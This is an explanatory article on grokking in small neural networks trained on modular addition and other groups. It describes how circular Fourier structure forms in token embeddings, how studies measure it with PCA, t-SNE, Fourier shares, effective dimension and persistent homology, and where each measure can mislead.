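# How the structure of modular arithmetic and other groups appears in the token embeddings of grokked neural networks

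## Modular addition, token embeddings and delayed generalisation

In grokking, which occurs in some neural networks, a network fits its training examples early, keeps failing on other examples for a long time, and then gets those right too, with no change to the data or the training rule. Researchers have studied it mostly in small networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime. In many of these networks, the learned vectors that represent the numbers end up on circles, and adding a fixed number corresponds to rotating by a fixed angle. The networks learn this arrangement even though the training data presents the numbers only as arbitrary symbols.

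The networks are small enough for people to analyse almost completely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes modular arithmetic as one of the early cases through which that research spread to the kind of network behind language models.

### The task

Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps round at a fixed number, the modulus. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 and ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. With modulus p, the numbers run from 0 to p−1, and the answer to a + b is the remainder when the sum is divided by p. Most of the experiments use a prime modulus, often 97.

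These numbers form a group under addition. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. It must include an identity element, which changes nothing, and an inverse for every element, which undoes it. For addition modulo 97, the identity is 0 and the inverse of 30 is 67. The non-zero numbers modulo a prime form a group under multiplication. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, called S5. Its operation is to carry out one reordering after another, and the result can depend on which comes first.

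An operation table lists the answer for every pair of elements. For addition modulo 97, it has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. The experimenter picks some of the cells at random as the training set and holds back the rest as a test set (some papers call it a "validation set"). In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained on a fifth of the table, 1,882 cells, and tested on the other 7,527. Generalising means filling in the held-back cells correctly.

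### How a number enters the network

Each number has its own token, and each token has an embedding, a list of perhaps a hundred or several hundred values. The embeddings are the rows of the embedding matrix, which has 97 rows and 512 columns in Manir and Rupa's transformer. The values start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. The part of the network after the embeddings, called the decoder, takes the embeddings of a and b and produces one score, or logit, for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit is the prediction.

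The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss on an example measures the network's error and is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. Training makes many small changes to the weights (the network's adjustable values) to lower the average loss on the training set. Weight decay also shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at every step, so a weight that does little to lower the loss ends up close to zero.

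The network receives each of the 97 numbers as an unrelated symbol, without its digits, so the token for 7 has no more in common with the token for 8 than with the token for 52. Because of this, as Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grokking*, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is the same problem for the network as adding modulo p−1, with the symbols renamed. For instance, the powers of 2 modulo 5 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so two of these numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents modulo 4. Consistent with this, division and subtraction needed about the same amount of training data in their experiments.

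Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved this observation for a two-layer network whose weights start at independent random values, trained by gradient descent or a similar rule. Scrambling the names of the inputs and outputs scrambles the trained networks in the same way and leaves them otherwise statistically unchanged, so learning modular addition is exactly as hard as learning any scrambled copy of it. The proof is for one simple architecture, though they note that the argument holds broadly. Any order that appears among the embeddings has to come from the equations in the training set.

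### The first report of grokking

Power and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found the delay by accident. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many example sums a model needs before it can add any two numbers, and left some runs going for days instead of hours. They came back to models that could do sums outside the training set.

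The network was a small transformer with two layers, a width of 128 and about 400,000 parameters, not counting the embeddings. Transformers use attention to pass information between positions in a sequence. Each example was a string of five tokens (first operand, operation sign, second operand, equals sign, answer), and only the answer counted towards the loss. The operations included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and products in S5.

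In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy took close to 1,000,000 to reach that level, with very little sign of generalisation in the first 100,000. They used no weight decay and ten times their usual number of steps to show how late generalisation can begin, so the thousandfold delay is an extreme case.

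The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found long delays when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise, while with larger sets training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. For products in S5, when the network trained on around 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%, but hardly changed the time needed to fit the training set. The network did not generalise on some operations. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised its training examples, even when given 95% of the table.

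The delay also depends heavily on the network's random starting point. Manir and Rupa trained the same two-layer network on addition modulo 97 from five random starting points. Four runs generalised, with delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had still not generalised when training stopped at 400,000 steps. In one run of this design, test accuracy stayed at about 19.9% for thousands of steps before it rose. Guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%, although Manir and Rupa describe 19.9% as near chance. The higher accuracy is probably due to symmetry. The network begins by summing its two input embeddings, so a + b and b + a are the same input, and about a fifth of the test pairs are training pairs in reverse order. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, saw the same effect in a network for addition modulo 23,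 which after memorising got the training pairs and their reversed versions right and failed on all the others.

Mohamadi and colleagues use the same symmetry under renaming to partly explain why memorising comes first. Early in training, a network behaves much like a kernel method, which makes predictions by comparing each new input with the training inputs, using a measure of similarity fixed in advance. They prove that a kernel method that treats all namings of the symbols alike can't do much better than outputting zero everywhere unless its training set includes at least some constant fraction of the whole table. To do better, the network has to change its features. Their bound is on squared error, and whether a similar one holds for the share of wrong answers is still open.

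### What weight decay does to the delay

The division run shows that grokking can happen without weight decay, but nearly every explanation of grokking involves it. When Power and colleagues compared training methods on S5, adding weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. Manir and Rupa varied the strength of weight decay in a one-layer transformer, with three runs at each setting. At 0.01, no run generalised within 400,000 steps. At 0.1, all three did, after a mean delay of about 203,000 steps, and at 0.5 the mean was about 35,000. Above 0.5, the figures are too noisy to rank. The strongest setting, 5.0, gave a mean of 24,000 steps over three runs and 50,800 when they repeated it with five. They also trained a network without attention, using a different training rule, and found that it could no longer fit even its training set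 when weight decay was too strong.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) helps to reconcile the division run with these results. It looks at training sets near the size where regularisation (weight decay and similar restraints) starts to be necessary. Without weight decay, generalisation on these sets sometimes begins and then abruptly stops, because rounding error in the softmax computation sets the training signal from a large share of the examples to exactly zero. So some of the failures without weight decay are caused by computer arithmetic, and are little evidence of what training would do with exact numbers.

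### The first pictures, and the circle of frequency k

Power and colleagues also used t-SNE to look for structure in the trained weights. This method plots high-dimensional vectors as points on a page, keeping neighbours close together where possible. In the plot for modular addition, a line joining each number to the number 8 higher forms a circular "number line". In the plot for S5, the points form clusters that match cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup.

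The vectors in these plots are the rows of the output layer, one for each possible answer, which the network uses to compute the logits. They are easy to mistake for the input embeddings, and the paper's heading uses the word "embeddings". Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024) likewise describes the network's arrangement of the inputs a and b as a circle. Power and colleagues found clear structure only in some networks, and it was more apparent in those trained with weight decay.

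Why steps of 8? To see this one needs the general form of the circles. A circle of frequency k places token t at the point

(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)).

Adding 1 to t turns the point by k/p of a full turn. On an ordinary clock p is 12 and k is 1, so neighbouring numbers are neighbours on the dial. With other frequencies they are not. Take p = 5 and k = 2, where each step of 1 turns the point by 144 degrees:

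| Token t | Angle (degrees) | Angle after removing full turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 144 | 144 |
| 2 | 288 | 288 |
| 3 | 432 | 72 |
| 4 | 576 | 216 |

The tokens appear around the circle in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. Although this isn't numerical order, adding the tokens' angles still corresponds to adding the tokens modulo 5. For example, the angles of 3 and 4 are 72 and 216 degrees, which add up to 288 degrees, the angle of 2, and 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5.

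The same holds for any k, because the angles of a and b always add up to the angle of a + b, up to full turns. A frequency fails only if it puts two different tokens on the same point. Tokens s and t coincide when p divides k(s − t). If p is prime and k is not a multiple of p, then p must divide s − t, so s and t are the same number. Every k from 1 to p−1 therefore puts the tokens on the corners of the same regular polygon, and k changes only which token is at which corner. Frequencies k and p−k give mirror images of one circle, so there are 48 different circles for p = 97. If the modulus is not prime, some frequencies fail. For p = 12 and k = 4, the tokens 0, 3, 6 and 9 share one point.

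Multiplying every number by k also only renames the symbols and leaves the addition table unchanged, so the task does not favour frequency 1 over frequency 30. The frequencies a network learns depend on details such as its design, its starting weights and the cells in its training set. Manir and Rupa examined the input embeddings of three networks trained on the same cells and found several frequencies in each. In one network, the five strongest were 6, 12, 21, 37 and 46. In the transformer, they were 16, 29, 32 and 34, together with a part that is the same for every token.

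A circle of frequency 12 could explain the number line in steps of 8. Since 8 × 12 = 96, one less than 97, adding 8 turns a point on this circle by 96/97 of a full turn, which moves it to the adjacent position. The numbers 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 96 would therefore fill one arc, followed by 7, 15, 23 and the rest of that class, with eight arcs in all, one for each remainder after division by 8. Power and colleagues coloured their points by these remainders and remarked that networks tend to arrange the numbers by them. They did not report a frequency, though, and a t-SNE plot is poorly suited to finding one because it distorts distances.

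A plot of the embeddings can suggest that a network has such circles, but people choose which plots to show and how to interpret them. A firmer test needs to measure a quantity, such as the strength of each frequency in the embedding matrix, and compare it with the value expected for an untrained network or one that has only memorised its training data.

It is also unclear whether networks generalise because their embeddings become circular, or whether both follow from something else in training. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the embeddings fully explain generalisation. It studied very small networks, of about 12,000 parameters, trained on addition modulo 7 and modulo 10. The concentration of the embeddings on single frequencies had essentially no correlation with generalisation, but periodicity in the network's output did predict it. This may not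 hold for networks trained with p = 97, because the networks studied had so few tokens and a hidden layer of only 16 units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that, even where the circles are clear, the fact that circular features can represent modular addition does not imply that training must find them.

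## How a circle is found in an embedding matrix

An embedding matrix that gives each of 113 tokens 128 coordinates describes 113 points in a space with too many dimensions to plot directly. A learned circle lies in a plane tilted relative to the coordinate axes, usually alongside a few other circles with different frequencies. Some tests for circles use only the points' positions, but connecting a circle to arithmetic requires a test that also uses the number each point represents.

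### Plots: PCA and t-SNE

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average embedding, picks the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The share of the variance along direction i is

q_i = σ_i² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + ...),

where the σ's are the singular values of the matrix, which measure its spread along each direction. A plot of the first two components works well for a network with a single circle, because a circle varies equally in two directions and not at all in the rest. Suppose instead that the network has m equally strong circles, each in its own plane. Then 2m directions tie, each with 1/(2m) of the variance, and the plot holds only 1/m of it. The choice among tied directions is arbitrary, so the two axes usually mix several planes and the plot can look shapeless.

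In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public release of two trained transformers with all their checkpoints, PCA did not reveal the circles in the network for p = 113. The network learned four frequencies, each accounting for 17 to 27% of the variance. The first two principal components held 30%, and the PCA plots looked the same at the start, after memorising and after grokking. When 575-lab projected the same embeddings onto the plane of a single frequency, the tokens lay on a clean circle. PCA does better when the circles differ in strength. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) plotted ten components in pairs and could match the pairs only loosely to five circles.

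Power and colleagues made the first pictures with t-SNE, which starts from a closeness a_st for every pair of tokens in the full space. It then moves points on the page, where their closeness is b_st, to minimise the sum of a_st log(a_st / b_st) over all pairs. Closeness falls quickly with distance, so pairs that are far apart in the full space contribute little to the sum. The picture also depends on a random start and on a setting for how many neighbours count.

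A t-SNE plot can show a neat ring even when the embeddings contain several circles. For circles with radii r_k in separate planes, the squared distance between tokens s and t is

2 Σ_k r_k² (1 − cos(2πk(s − t)/p)),

a formula that Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, give for equal radii. It depends only on the difference s − t. Every token therefore has its nearest neighbours at the same step, and t-SNE can string the tokens into one closed line. The number line in steps of 8 that Power and colleagues saw fits a single circle of frequency 12, but it fits frequencies 12 and 24 together just as well.

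### The Fourier spectrum and its concentration

The discrete Fourier transform uses the token numbers directly. For each frequency k it computes

F_k = Σ_t E_t e^(−2πikt/p),

where E_t is the embedding of token t. F_k has one complex number per coordinate, and its real and imaginary parts are two directions that span the plane of circle k. The strength of the frequency is |F_k|², the sum of the squared sizes of those numbers. Dividing by the total over k = 1 to (p−1)/2 gives its share, s_k. Frequency 0 is the average embedding, so the total leaves it out.

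For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies. In a random embedding, each gets a share of about 1/56, or 1.8%. With 128 coordinates, these shares vary by only about 0.16 percentage points, and the largest is typically near 2.2%. The shares of 17 to 27% in 575-lab's network are therefore too large to be due to chance.

Manir and Rupa measured the combined share of the five strongest frequencies for p = 97, where chance would give little more than 10%. They found 98.5% in a transformer and about 75% in two networks without attention. However, the transformer's five include frequency 0, so some of the 98.5% does not come from circles.

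A network may not use every strong frequency in its embeddings to compute the answer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found six frequencies of significant strength in the embeddings of a transformer for p = 113, but the later parts of the network appeared to use only five of them. Identifying the key frequencies therefore also requires evidence from the decoder.

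A plot in the plane of one frequency should also be interpreted carefully, because the analyst has chosen the plane to favour a circle. 575-lab measured the fraction of the variance in each plane that oscillates at that plane's frequency. The choice of plane alone produces about 50%, whereas the fraction for the four learned circles was between 97.6% and 99.6%.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, condenses the spectrum into one number. For K frequencies with shares that add up to 1, it is

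G = (1/2K) Σ_i Σ_j |s_i − s_j|.

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal. If m of the K frequencies have equal shares and the rest have nothing, it is 1 − m/K. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) lists among its advantages that it depends only on relative sizes and allows comparisons between lists of different lengths. Such comparisons can mislead when counting circles, because the coefficient measures the fraction of frequencies that a network leaves unused. Five equal circles give 0.91 for p = 113, which has 56 frequencies, but 0.83 for p = 59, which has 29. One can instead estimate the number of circles with 1/Σ s_k², which equals m for m equal circles.

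In Nanda and colleagues' network, the Gini coefficient stayed roughly flat while the network memorised and rose sharply between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when the test loss fell. But a high value does not prove that a network generalises. In the network studied by He and colleagues, the weights already became much sparser in frequency during memorisation, when the network had learned a distorted Fourier solution that fitted only the training set. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), sparsity is a good indicator of grokking for addition, but for multiplication a measure of the bias towards sines or cosines works better.

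### Effective dimension

Effective dimension, which many papers call effective rank, summarises the PCA shares without using the token numbers:

D = exp(−Σ_i q_i log q_i).

The sum is the entropy of the variance shares. With 2m equal shares, the entropy is log 2m, so D = 2m, or two dimensions per circle. 575-lab reports the eight largest singular values, which range from 6.19 down to 4.63. These alone give D = 7.8, close to the 8 expected for four circles, but their directions hold only about 92% of the variance. If the remaining 8% were spread evenly over the other 104 directions, D would rise to 12.7, so a small residue can raise D about as much as two extra circles would.

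The table gives values for five ideal embeddings with p = 113. The entries for random numbers are approximate averages.

| Embedding | Variance in first two components | Effective dimension | Largest frequency share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle | 100% | 2 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Four equal circles | 25% | 8 | 25% | 0.93 |
| Random, 8 coordinates | 35% | 7.7 | 3.6% | 0.20 |
| Random, 128 coordinates | 6% | 72 | 2.2% | 0.05 |
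| One-hot (a separate coordinate for each token) | 1.8% | 112 | 1.8% | 0 |

Four circles and eight random coordinates have almost the same effective dimension, and they differ clearly only in the last two columns. A fall in effective dimension therefore shows that the embeddings have become simpler, but the simpler structure may have nothing to do with arithmetic.

Another family of methods estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring points, but these can fail badly on circles. The common two-nearest-neighbour method uses the ratio of each point's second-smallest distance to its smallest. On ideal circles, tokens t + n and t − n are equally far from t, so the ratio is always 1 and the formula gives 0/0. When Kam and colleagues tried the method on the learned embeddings of a network for p = 47 that had generalised perfectly, it estimated a dimension of 68 for points in a 64-dimensional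 space.

### Counting loops

Persistent homology finds loops at every scale. It joins all pairs of points closer than some distance, fills in every triangle whose three sides are present, and repeats this as the distance increases. A loop appears when a ring of edges closes and disappears once triangles fill it. Its persistence is the difference between the distances at which it appears and disappears. For 113 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the ring closes at 0.06 and fills in at about 1.74, so the persistence is about 1.7. Accidental loops in a random cloud of points have low persistence because they fill in soon after they close.

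In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) applied this to transformers and to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain networks without attention) for p = 113, 149 and 197, with five seeds per setting. In the transformers for p = 197, the persistence of the strongest loop among the token embeddings stayed near 0.08 during memorisation and settled between 0.20 and 0.25 after grokking. The total persistence of all loops rose from about 20 to between 30 and 50.

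They also scrambled part of the training labels. With up to 10% scrambled, the transformers still generalised, and the correlation between the strongest loop and test accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.80. At 20% the transformers only memorised and the correlation fell to 0.08. The result is much weaker for the MLPs' embeddings, where the correlation was 0.49 even with clean labels, with a standard deviation of 0.41 between runs. A reliable signal appeared only in the MLPs' deeper layers.

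The method cannot detect whether the tokens are in a meaningful order around the ring, and more data would not change this. Relabeling the tokens moves no points, so a ring in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 has the same persistence as a ring in a meaningless order. PCA and effective dimension have the same limitation.

### What symmetry has to mean

It is tempting to describe the finding as symmetry: the network has learned vectors that respect addition, so adding 1 to a number corresponds to one fixed operation on its vector. Put precisely, there is a single matrix R with

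R E_t = E_(t+1) for every t, counting modulo p.

Untrained embeddings often pass this test. One-hot vectors pass it perfectly, because R only has to move every coordinate along by one place.

Almost any random embedding with at least as many coordinates as tokens also has a shift matrix R. Its token vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and a matrix can send independent vectors anywhere, so the equation above can simply be used to define R. This argument doesn't depend on addition and would give a matrix for any reordering of the tokens. Ding and colleagues similarly point out that, for any chosen frequency, some linear projection of such a random embedding puts the tokens on a perfect circle. Nanda and colleagues used 128 coordinates for 113 tokens, and Manir and Rupa used 512 for 97. In networks of that size, the existence of a shift matrix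 or a circular projection is not by itself evidence of learning.

The test becomes demanding when the embeddings occupy few dimensions. Suppose that they span only n dimensions and that R exists. Applying R to F_k shifts every token by one, which gives

R F_k = Σ_t E_(t+1) e^(−2πikt/p) = e^(2πik/p) F_k.

Each non-zero F_k is therefore an eigenvector of R, meaning that R only multiplies it by a number, and that number is different for every k. Eigenvectors with different multipliers are linearly independent, so at most n of the F_k can be non-zero. Since k and p − k belong to the same circle, the embedding contains at most n/2 circles.

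With eight dimensions, shift symmetry allows at most four frequencies. A random embedding with eight coordinates contains all 56 and has no shift matrix. An embedding can easily have either low dimension or shift symmetry without the network learning any arithmetic, but having both limits its spectrum to a few frequencies.

One-hot vectors are the opposite extreme, with all 56 circles at equal strength. Kam and colleagues prove that they form a regular simplex, the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, in which every token is equally far from every other. Renaming the tokens in any way leaves this arrangement unchanged, so its symmetry isn't specific to addition. It contains no loop, because all edges appear at the same distance and all triangles fill in at once. In the grokked networks, training concentrates the embeddings on a few frequencies, so the Fourier shares are stronger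 evidence than any statement about symmetry.

### Measuring at grokking or at convergence

Many papers study a network at the moment its test accuracy rises. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tested whether the embeddings have settled by then, using effective dimension as the measure. The main experiments trained an MLP on addition and on multiplication for 200,000 steps, with p = 59 and 128 coordinates per token. Truong fixed the overall size of the weights at one of nine levels for addition and one of seven for multiplication, and ran six seeds at each level. Truong dated grokking to the first step with a median test accuracy of at least 0.9, and compression to the first later step by which effective dimension had completed 90% of its remaining fall.

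The embeddings were still far from their final form when the networks grokked. In the addition networks that generalised fastest, the effective dimension was about 50 at grokking and about 7 at the end of training. A 59-by-128 matrix of random numbers has an effective dimension of about 47, so by this measure the embeddings looked untrained even though the network already answered most test questions correctly. Across all levels at which the embeddings compressed, the effective dimension at grokking was a median of 3.3 times its final value. Compression came 18,000 steps after grokking for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as many steps as grokking had taken.

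Measuring effective dimension only at grokking can also hide differences between networks. At the lowest weight level, accuracy stalled near 0.99 and effective dimension fell only from 46 at grokking to 42 later. At the next level up, effective dimension fell from 48 to 12.

The effect is smaller in transformers. In a one-layer transformer, the median overstatement was a factor of 1.34 among runs that generalised and settled (16 of 21 runs reached 0.9 test accuracy). The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network. When Truong added it to a transformer and changed nothing else, the share of the compression already complete at grokking fell from 87% to 25%. That comparison used few seeds and shorter training, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Even a late measurement can mislead, because in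 some MLPs with weak weight decay, effective dimension levelled off at about 22 after grokking and collapsed to 4 much later.

Truong names no published result that this error invalidated, and effective dimension is not the same as the Fourier spectrum. But the spectrum of 575-lab's network for p = 113 shows a similar pattern. The four frequencies that survived accounted for 54% of the variance when test accuracy passed 90%, at step 10,017, and 92% by the end. A fifth frequency still accounted for 7% at step 12,000 before fading, so an early count would have given five circles. After step 15,000, the only changes were noise.

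### Measuring in the task's own basis

The Fourier spectrum depends on the order in which the tokens are listed. Numerical order is right for addition, but multiplication needs the order of successive powers, such as 1, 2, 4, 3 for p = 5. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured the effect of using the wrong order in 60 two-layer transformers trained on multiplication, 20 each for p = 59, 97 and 113. The study examined first-layer hidden units, not embeddings, so its results apply to embeddings only by analogy.

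For each unit, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all inputs with the same answer and found the strongest frequency in the resulting list of averages. The score is the share of units whose strongest frequency is the most common one, rescaled so that the share expected by chance gives 0 and a share of 100% gives 1. Sivasankar then computed the score from the same activations with the answers listed in the order of powers, in numerical order and in random orders.

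The score in the order of powers reached 0.5 before both alternatives in all 60 networks, and in 59 of 60 when the score had to stay there for 500 steps. Part of this lead is an artefact, because untrained networks already score higher in that order. For p = 97, the level that only 5% of untrained networks exceed was 0.24 in the order of powers and 0.05 in numerical order. When Sivasankar required the same rise above each order's untrained level, the order of powers still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for every prime.

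Using the wrong order mainly makes the signal appear later, rather than hiding it. An artificial layer in which all units share one frequency scores 1.00 in the order of powers and still scores around 0.35 to 0.40 in the other orders. The comparison gave the same result for most of six other groups, but it failed for the symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon once Sivasankar required equal rises. In networks for that group, about half of the structure is in components that the score leaves out.

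The study also found that ranking frequencies k and p − k separately makes frequency counts unreliable. The two are always equally strong, so rounding error determines which one the program counts for each unit. On one group with 72 elements, this lowered the score of a perfectly organised layer from 1.00 to 0.52.

### Controls

Shuffling the token labels and recomputing the spectrum gives a fair chance level, because it keeps the points and removes only their link with arithmetic. Trained embeddings occupy fewer dimensions than untrained ones, so their shares vary more by chance. With eight dimensions, the largest share after shuffling would be about 3.6%, against 2.2% for an untrained matrix with 128 coordinates. Shuffling doesn't change PCA, effective dimension or loops, so it can't serve as a control for them. A badly chosen shuffle can also fail without anyone noticing. Sivasankar withdrew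 the significance test used in an earlier version of the study because shuffling had never changed the score by more than rounding error.

Separating the effects of generalising from those of long training requires a network that memorises and never generalises. Tang and colleagues' runs with 20% of the labels scrambled serve this purpose because they trained for as many steps as the others. Such networks are even more necessary because He and colleagues found a lot of frequency sparsity during memorisation.

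Describing even a single setting requires several seeds. 575-lab ran the same code twice with the same seed and training examples and got four frequencies in one run and five in the other, which it attributes to GPU rounding differences. Truong's first, smaller set of addition runs gave a correlation of 0.95 between the fixed weight level and the time of compression, but the correlation fell to 0.29 with nine levels.

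Measurements throughout training show that the timing of a circle's formation relative to the rise in accuracy varies. In 575-lab's network, the circle of frequency 34 was already clean at step 4,100, long before the network generalised, while that of frequency 26 became clean only at step 10,300. In the transformers of Tang and colleagues, the loops changed about 1,000 steps after accuracy did, but checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so this delay is only two measurements long. In their MLPs there was hardly any delay.

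An early signal is weak evidence in any case, because anything that changes during memorisation will also come before grokking. In all 179 of Sivasankar's runs that grokked, across multiplication and the six other groups, the network memorised its training set before it generalised. The time when the units converged on a shared frequency had a correlation of only 0.18 with the time of grokking. Sivasankar withdrew the earlier version's claim that this convergence causes grokking, because the experiment behind it had changed the weight decay without directly changing the convergence.

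## Parallelograms and circles: the first theory of structured embeddings

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason why structure in the embeddings, such as a circle, should help a network with sums outside its training set. They argued in *Towards Understanding Grokking* that some arrangements of the embeddings force the right answer on those sums, and that training moves the embeddings towards such arrangements. Their exact results are for a very small model of ordinary addition, without wrap-around. They then looked for similar behaviour in a transformer that adds modulo 53.

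### A decoder that receives only a sum

The small model looks up the embeddings of a and b, adds them, and passes the result to the decoder, a plain multilayer network:

(a, b) → Dec(E_a + E_b).

Each possible answer c has a target output Y_c. In one version of the task, the targets are fixed random vectors that the decoder has to reproduce, and another version is ordinary classification. With p = 10, the inputs run from 0 to 9 and the answers from 0 to 18. Since a + b and b + a count as the same input, there are p(p+1)/2 = 55 different pairs.

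The decoder can't distinguish two pairs whose embeddings have the same sum. Suppose that 6 + 8 is in the training set, 5 + 9 is not, and

E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8.

A network that has fitted its training set gives Dec(E_6 + E_8) = Y_14. Since E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8, the decoder also outputs Y_14 for 5 + 9, which is correct because 5 + 9 is also 14. The equality also means that the line from E_5 to E_9 and the line from E_6 to E_8 have the same midpoint, so the four points are the corners of a parallelogram (possibly a flattened one).

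The same mechanism could also produce a wrong answer. If E_5 + E_9 happened to equal E_6 + E_7, the network would give both pairs the same answer even though 5 + 9 and 6 + 7 differ. Liu and colleagues prove that such false parallelograms can't exist at zero training loss when both pairs are in the training set, but the proof doesn't cover parallelograms that involve a held-out pair.

### The representation quality index

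To measure how much of this structure an embedding has, Liu and colleagues count parallelograms. The representation quality index (RQI) is

RQI = (parallelograms present in the embedding) / (parallelograms that correct addition allows),

with a small tolerance for numerical error. For p = 4, correct addition allows three, from 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. If the numbers lie evenly spaced along a line, all the parallelograms are present and the index is 1. Random embeddings almost always score 0.

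The parallelograms can also be used to predict accuracy. The predicted accuracy is the fraction of all pairs that are either in the training set or form a parallelogram with a training pair. For p = 10, with one coordinate per token, this prediction agreed well with the measured accuracy across training sets of different sizes. Part of this agreement is automatic, because both figures include the training pairs, which the network gets right. The meaningful comparison is between how far each figure rises above the training pairs' share of all pairs.

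*Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026) reports a similar relation using a different measure of representation quality. The networks learned an algebra of complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are integers modulo 7. When training data was scarce, their test accuracy rose with representation quality.

### How training pairs fix the positions

Why would parallelograms form at all? Take two training pairs with the same answer. At zero training loss, the decoder gives the same output for both. If the decoder is injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs, then the two sums must be equal. Every such coincidence in the training set therefore puts an equation on the embeddings, and the equations combine. Liu and colleagues work through an example with p = 6:

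- 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 have the same answer, so E_3 − E_0 = E_4 − E_1.
- 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 have the same answer, so E_4 − E_1 = E_5 − E_2. The points for 3, 4 and 5 are now a shifted copy of those for 0, 1 and 2. This gives a parallelogram that neither equation contained, E_0 + E_5 = E_2 + E_3.
- 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 put 1 halfway between 0 and 2, and therefore 4 halfway between 3 and 5.
- 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 put 3 halfway between 2 and 4, so all six numbers lie evenly spaced along a line.

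These are seven of the 21 possible pairs. (The paper lists eight, but it counts 2 + 4 twice.) They determine all the positions, up to shifting and stretching the line. But their only sums are 2, 4 and 6, and a decoder cannot infer a random target vector that was absent from its training data. Even with a perfect index, this network could reliably answer only 8 of the 21 pairs.

### The effective loss and the 40% threshold

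Real training changes the embeddings and the decoder together, which is hard to analyse. Liu and colleagues replace it with an "effective loss", a simplified stand-in that depends only on the embeddings:

ℓ_eff = (average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|²) / Σ_k |E_k|².

The average runs over all cases in which two training pairs, (i, j) and (m, n), have the same sum. The division prevents the trivial solution in which all embeddings shrink to zero.

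With one coordinate per token, R can stand for the list of all p positions. If the embeddings move steadily downhill on this loss, R follows

dR/dt = −HR,

where H is a matrix that depends on the training set. The solution is a sum of fixed patterns, each of which shrinks like e^(−λt) with its own eigenvalue λ. Two eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting or stretching a perfect line leaves every equation satisfied. The next one, λ_3, belongs to the slowest remaining departure from a line, and Liu and colleagues call it the grokking rate. With learning rate η, this departure shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 1/(λ_3 η) steps. Both the simulated embeddings and those of a trained network reached the line after about three such periods.

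If λ_3 is zero as well, the training pairs allow some arrangement other than a line, and further training on the effective loss won't remove it. For p = 10, the probability that a random training set allows only a line rises sharply at around 40% of the data, or 22 pairs.

A rough count explains this figure. Two of the ten positions can be chosen freely, because the embeddings can be shifted and stretched, so the training set has to supply eight equations to fix the rest. A sum that occurs in n training pairs supplies n − 1 equations. On average, 22 random pairs include nearly 14 different sums, so they supply just over eight equations. The 40% threshold is specific to p = 10, because the number of equations needed grows with p while the number of pairs grows with p². For p = 97 the same count gives a minimum of about 5%, so the 40% threshold is a poor guide to how much data the larger networks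 in other experiments should need.

In the experiments with p = 10, the number of steps needed to reach an index of 0.95 also changed sharply near 40%. Above the threshold, λ_3 increases on average with the amount of data, so structure should form faster. The trained networks followed this trend, which Power and colleagues had already seen in the time to generalisation, but the predicted step counts were only roughly right. The trained networks also usually had far fewer parallelograms than their training sets implied.

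### Four phases of learning

The effective loss leaves out the decoder, so it cannot explain why a network fits its training set long before it generalises. For this, Liu and colleagues trained the small model with many combinations of learning rates for the embeddings and the decoder, and of weight decay on the decoder. They sorted the runs into four phases:

| Phase | Over 90% training accuracy within 100,000 steps | Over 90% validation accuracy within 100,000 steps | Steps between the two |
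|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

The cut-offs are conventions. The slow division run of Power and colleagues would count as memorisation here.

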